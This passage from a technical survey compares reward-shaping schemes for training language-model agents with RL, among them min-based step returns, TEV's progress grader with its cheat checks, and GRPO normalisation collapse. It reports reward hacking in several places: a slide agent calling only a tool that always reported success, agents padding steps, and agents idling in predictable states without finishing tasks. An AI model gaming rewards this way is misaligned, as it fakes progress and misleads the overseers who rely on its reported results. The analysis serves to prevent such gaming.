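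The paper's alternative makes the return from any step the lowest score among that step and the ones after it. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in four steps | 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Thinks for twelve steps, never answers | 0.6 each | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Makes a mistake in the third of eight steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, then 0.8 five times | 5.9 | 0.1 |

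Summing the step rewards ranks the attempt without an answer first and the correct solution last, while taking the minimum ranks the correct solution first. Padding an attempt with extra steps can't raise its minimum. In the third attempt, the first three steps have a return of 0.1 and the later ones 0.8, so the penalty falls on the mistake and the steps before it. In the paper's own example, the probability of the first incorrect step fell the most.

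Using the minimum doesn't improve the scores themselves. If the model gave each thinking step 0.95, the attempt without an answer would still get the higher reward under both rules. A very short attempt also has few steps that could receive a low score. Training still needs a separate reward for the right answer.

Agents that use tools can exploit summed step rewards even more easily. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to make slides received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. One slide-review tool reported success whatever state the slides were in. The model ended up calling only that tool, and collected a total reward of 0.35 in an attempt. The training curve had looked healthy, with the average reward rising steadily from about −1 towards 0. The paper also attributes the failure to the lack of any penalty for drifting from the original model.

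### Progress measured against a known answer

The slide-making agent could exploit its reward because it could report success without making any progress. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by building tasks backward from the answer. For each type of task, a program generates a complete and correct set of data, damages it in known ways and gives the agent the damaged files. One task is to turn six months of messy retail records into a clean database with two accurate reports. The researchers built 1,170 tasks, including software, mathematics and security problems. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can grade the agent's files after each turn without a learned reward model.

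The grader divides the work into parts and gives each a weight and a list of prerequisites. In the retail task, for example, the links between tables depend on the tables themselves. A part's credit is the lowest score among that part and everything it depends on:

Φ = sum over all parts of weight × lowest score among the part and its prerequisites

Suppose the customer table is correct and has weight 0.2, the sales table scores 0.4 and has weight 0.4, and the links between them look perfect and have weight 0.4. Without prerequisites, Φ would be 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.76. With prerequisites, the links count for only 0.4 of their weight, so Φ is 0.52. An agent therefore can't get much credit for a polished summary of wrong data.

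Every task must pass eight automatic checks before training. One runs 14 cheats, including empty output, a minimal file in the right format, a copy of the input and a search for the hidden answers, and requires each to score exactly zero. Others confirm that progress falls when someone damages finished work, that it reaches 1 along a correct solution, and that the progress grader shares no code with the program that decides success. This last check addresses the weakness of Robo-Dopamine, where one model did both jobs. A policy in training may still find a cheat that the researchers didn't think of.

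### A reward that gives up policy invariance

Hu and colleagues reward an attempt with

1 if it passes + 0.25 × final progress

Each turn earns a quarter of the change in progress, Φ. Since Φ starts at zero, these rewards add up to a quarter of its final value. Potential-based shaping would subtract that total at the end, but the researchers deliberately keep it because subtracting it would make all failures earn the same again.

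The benefit was measured on the retail task, where a 27-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of 12 versions, both before and after training. All 192 attempts failed, so a sparse reward would have given no training signal. But final progress varied within all 24 groups of eight, with typical values of 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1. One attempt completed the database but never submitted it, which earns 0.25 instead of 1.25.

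Any passing attempt earns 1.25, and no failing attempt can earn more than 0.25. This protects the ranking of single attempts but not of policies that sometimes fail. Let p be a policy's chance of passing, φ the average final progress of its failures, and λ the weight on progress, here 0.25. Then

expected reward = p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λφ

Suppose policy A passes less often than policy B. A's lead over B is

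(p_A − p_B)(1 + λ) + λ[(1 − p_A)φ_A − (1 − p_B)φ_B]

A does best if its failures are almost complete and B's achieve nothing, so set φ_A to 1 and φ_B to 0. A can then come out ahead only if

p_B − p_A < λ(1 − p_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2. A policy that passes 20 percentage points less often can therefore never win, but a smaller gap can be reversed:

| Policy | Passes | Average progress of failures | Reward from passes | Reward from failures | Total |
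|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.2025 | 0.3275 |
| B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.27 |

B passes twice as often and still loses. It would have to pass about 25% of the time to catch up.

As the agent improves, such reversals occur only when B's advantage over A is smaller. If A passes half the time, a reversal requires an advantage under 10 points, and if A passes 90% of the time, under 2. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed only 3.2% of the tasks, and at that pass rate the limit is about 19 points. The distortion is therefore largest early in training, when the progress reward is also most useful.

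Under the same formula, an agent at progress 0.9 earns 0.225 by stopping. If a failed attempt to finish would destroy all its work, it should try only when its chance of success is above 18%. With a sparse reward, any chance would be worth taking. A policy that always passes, if one exists, is best under both rewards.

### How much the progress reward helped

Hu and colleagues compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of the easier tasks. They tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a separate benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, giving it five attempts at each.

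| Training reward | Average score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Sparse | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Level of progress | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Change in progress, one average for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Change in progress, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

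These differences are small. On 18 tasks, 11% is two tasks and 6% is one, and the difference between 7% and 6% is about one attempt in 90. The average score, which gives partial credit, is the same for the level reward and the full method. The paper lists only one random seed, so another training run could easily change the order.

The level reward also differed in that it credited each turn only for the progress at that moment, not for what followed. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained this way produced longer attempts and more often ran out of space before submitting. These effects are expected from a level reward, but they hardly show in the test scores.

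The reduction in computing time is clearer. The training program discards groups whose rewards are all identical and samples new ones. The sparse reward produced so many of these groups that each training step took almost twice as much computing time as with the progress reward.

The larger model made bigger gains. After training with the progress reward, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 17%. It succeeded in 16% of single attempts, up from 12%. On part of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, its single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%. These gains are measured against the model before this training, so they combine the effect of the progress reward with that of the new training tasks.

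### Paying once for each piece of evidence

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with more test episodes in *ViStep-RL*. Their agents look through a series of images, use tools such as text recognition, and save notes because each image disappears when the next one arrives. As in TEV, a part of the task counts as completed only once its prerequisites do. The agent's reward is the change in the share of parts completed, plus some early credit for retrieving the right notes, minus a penalty for errors.

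Suppose a task has ten equal parts and lasts 20 steps, and the agent completes one part by saving a useful note at step 5. A reward for the change in progress gives 0.1 once for the note. A reward for the current level of progress adds 0.1 at every step from 5 through 20, for a total of 1.6, even if the agent never uses the note.

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward and counted the episodes in which it got both the answer and all the required evidence right:

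| Progress reward | 500 main test episodes | 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Level of progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |

On the main test, rewarding changes in progress beat rewarding the level of progress by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. The interval probably understates the uncertainty because it accounts for the choice of test episodes but not for variation between training runs. Rewarding the level also did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, by six episodes in 500.

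Correct answers earn their credit through the progress term, so removing it in the middle row left only the penalties for errors, not a sparse reward. A fairer test used a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the rest of the training method the same. On another set of 200 episodes, rewarding only the final answer gave 53.5% and rewarding changes in progress gave 60.0%, a difference of 13 episodes.

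This reward isn't policy-invariant either. With ten equal parts, a correct answer adds 0.1 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.1, so an agent that is only 40% sure should not answer. If the reward only counted correct answers, the agent should guess.

### Asking a general model how far the agent has got

TEV and ViStep-RL need a program that can check each part of the task. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general language model could judge progress without being trained to do so. They used two text-based simulations in which an agent does household chores (ALFWorld) or school science experiments (ScienceWorld).

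Seven models were given pairs of unfinished attempts at the same task and had to choose the one that had achieved more. They were right 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The attempts could follow different routes, so counting steps was not enough. But the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal progress from the ALFWorld test, which made it easier.

Training requires numerical values, so the researchers had a model use one successful demonstration of each task to write a list of milestones and assign each a value between 0 and 1. Φ is the value of the furthest milestone reached. Placing an attempt on this list was harder, and accuracy averaged 74.7%. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time in ALFWorld and about 15% in ScienceWorld.

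With these imperfect estimates, training still went better than with GRPO on final outcomes. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model in training | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with progress | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
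| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The gain averages 5.1 points and appears in all six comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the progress estimates may not account for all of it. The new method gives each step its own advantage, whereas the outcome-only version gives every step in an attempt the same one. The new method also benefits from a successful demonstration of every task.

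The shaping formula uses a γ of 0.99, but the algorithm discounts later rewards by 0.9405 per step. Zhao and colleagues chose this mismatch so that agents earn more for making progress early and keeping it. As with the robots, the mismatch leaves a small level reward. Suppose an agent is at progress 0.9, and its last step either earns the success reward of 1 or drops its progress to 0. Waiting indefinitely is worth −0.15, and trying is worth 1.99 times the chance of success, minus 0.9. The agent therefore earns more by waiting if its chance of success is below about 38%.

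### When a tiny reward takes over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a much worse result, also in ALFWorld. Agents predicted what they would see after their next action. They earned 10 for completing the task, plus a shaping reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. The shaping reward could total at most 0.1 over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward and standard GRPO collapsed or, in one synthetic environment, stalled. In ALFWorld, agents ended up predicting perfectly but using all 50 steps without ever completing a task. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprises wouldn't stay in a dark room forever.

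The cause is that GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts fail with final progress of 0.26, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. Their advantages are −0.96, −0.96, 0.59 and 1.34 whether the weight on progress is 0.25 or 0.0025, because the weight multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation and so cancels out. The reward of 10 dominates in a group with some successes, but in a group of failures the agent learns mainly from the prediction reward, however small it is. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1% or less with all three.

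The agent then drifts towards predictable situations, completes fewer tasks and produces more groups of failures. Once its predictions are perfect, they stop changing, so the shaping reward disappears and nothing leads the agent back to the task. Removing the division from the start prevented the collapse, but removing it after a collapse didn't help.

Wang changed the ingredients one at a time with a 4-billion-parameter model:

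| Prediction reward | Division by the spread | Groups of failures | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 1.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Discarded | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 51.6% |
| No | No | Kept | 52.6% |

The last two rows are practically equal, so without the division the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt. Each row is one training run, but the collapse is far too large to be noise. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4% but didn't get stuck at zero, apparently because the agent couldn't learn to control the numbers.

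Potential-based shaping wouldn't have guaranteed safety here even with the right final potential, because the potential scores the agent's own predictions and so depends on the policy as well as the state.

Hu and colleagues cite Wang's result and argue that their own reward is safe because Φ measures exact progress towards the correct answer. The World Potential Model experiments offer some support for this. They also used ALFWorld, rewarded changes in a potential and divided by the spread, but their potential measured task progress. Success went up. The models and training budgets differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

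TEV may also have avoided the problem simply because its program didn't divide. Its main text gives the formula with the division, but its description of the training recipe mentions only subtracting the group mean. Without the division, λ would have kept its intended size in groups where every attempt failed. With the division, lowering λ from 0.25 to 0.05 would still reduce the largest possible reversal in expected reward from 20 points to about 5, but it wouldn't change what the agent learns from those groups.
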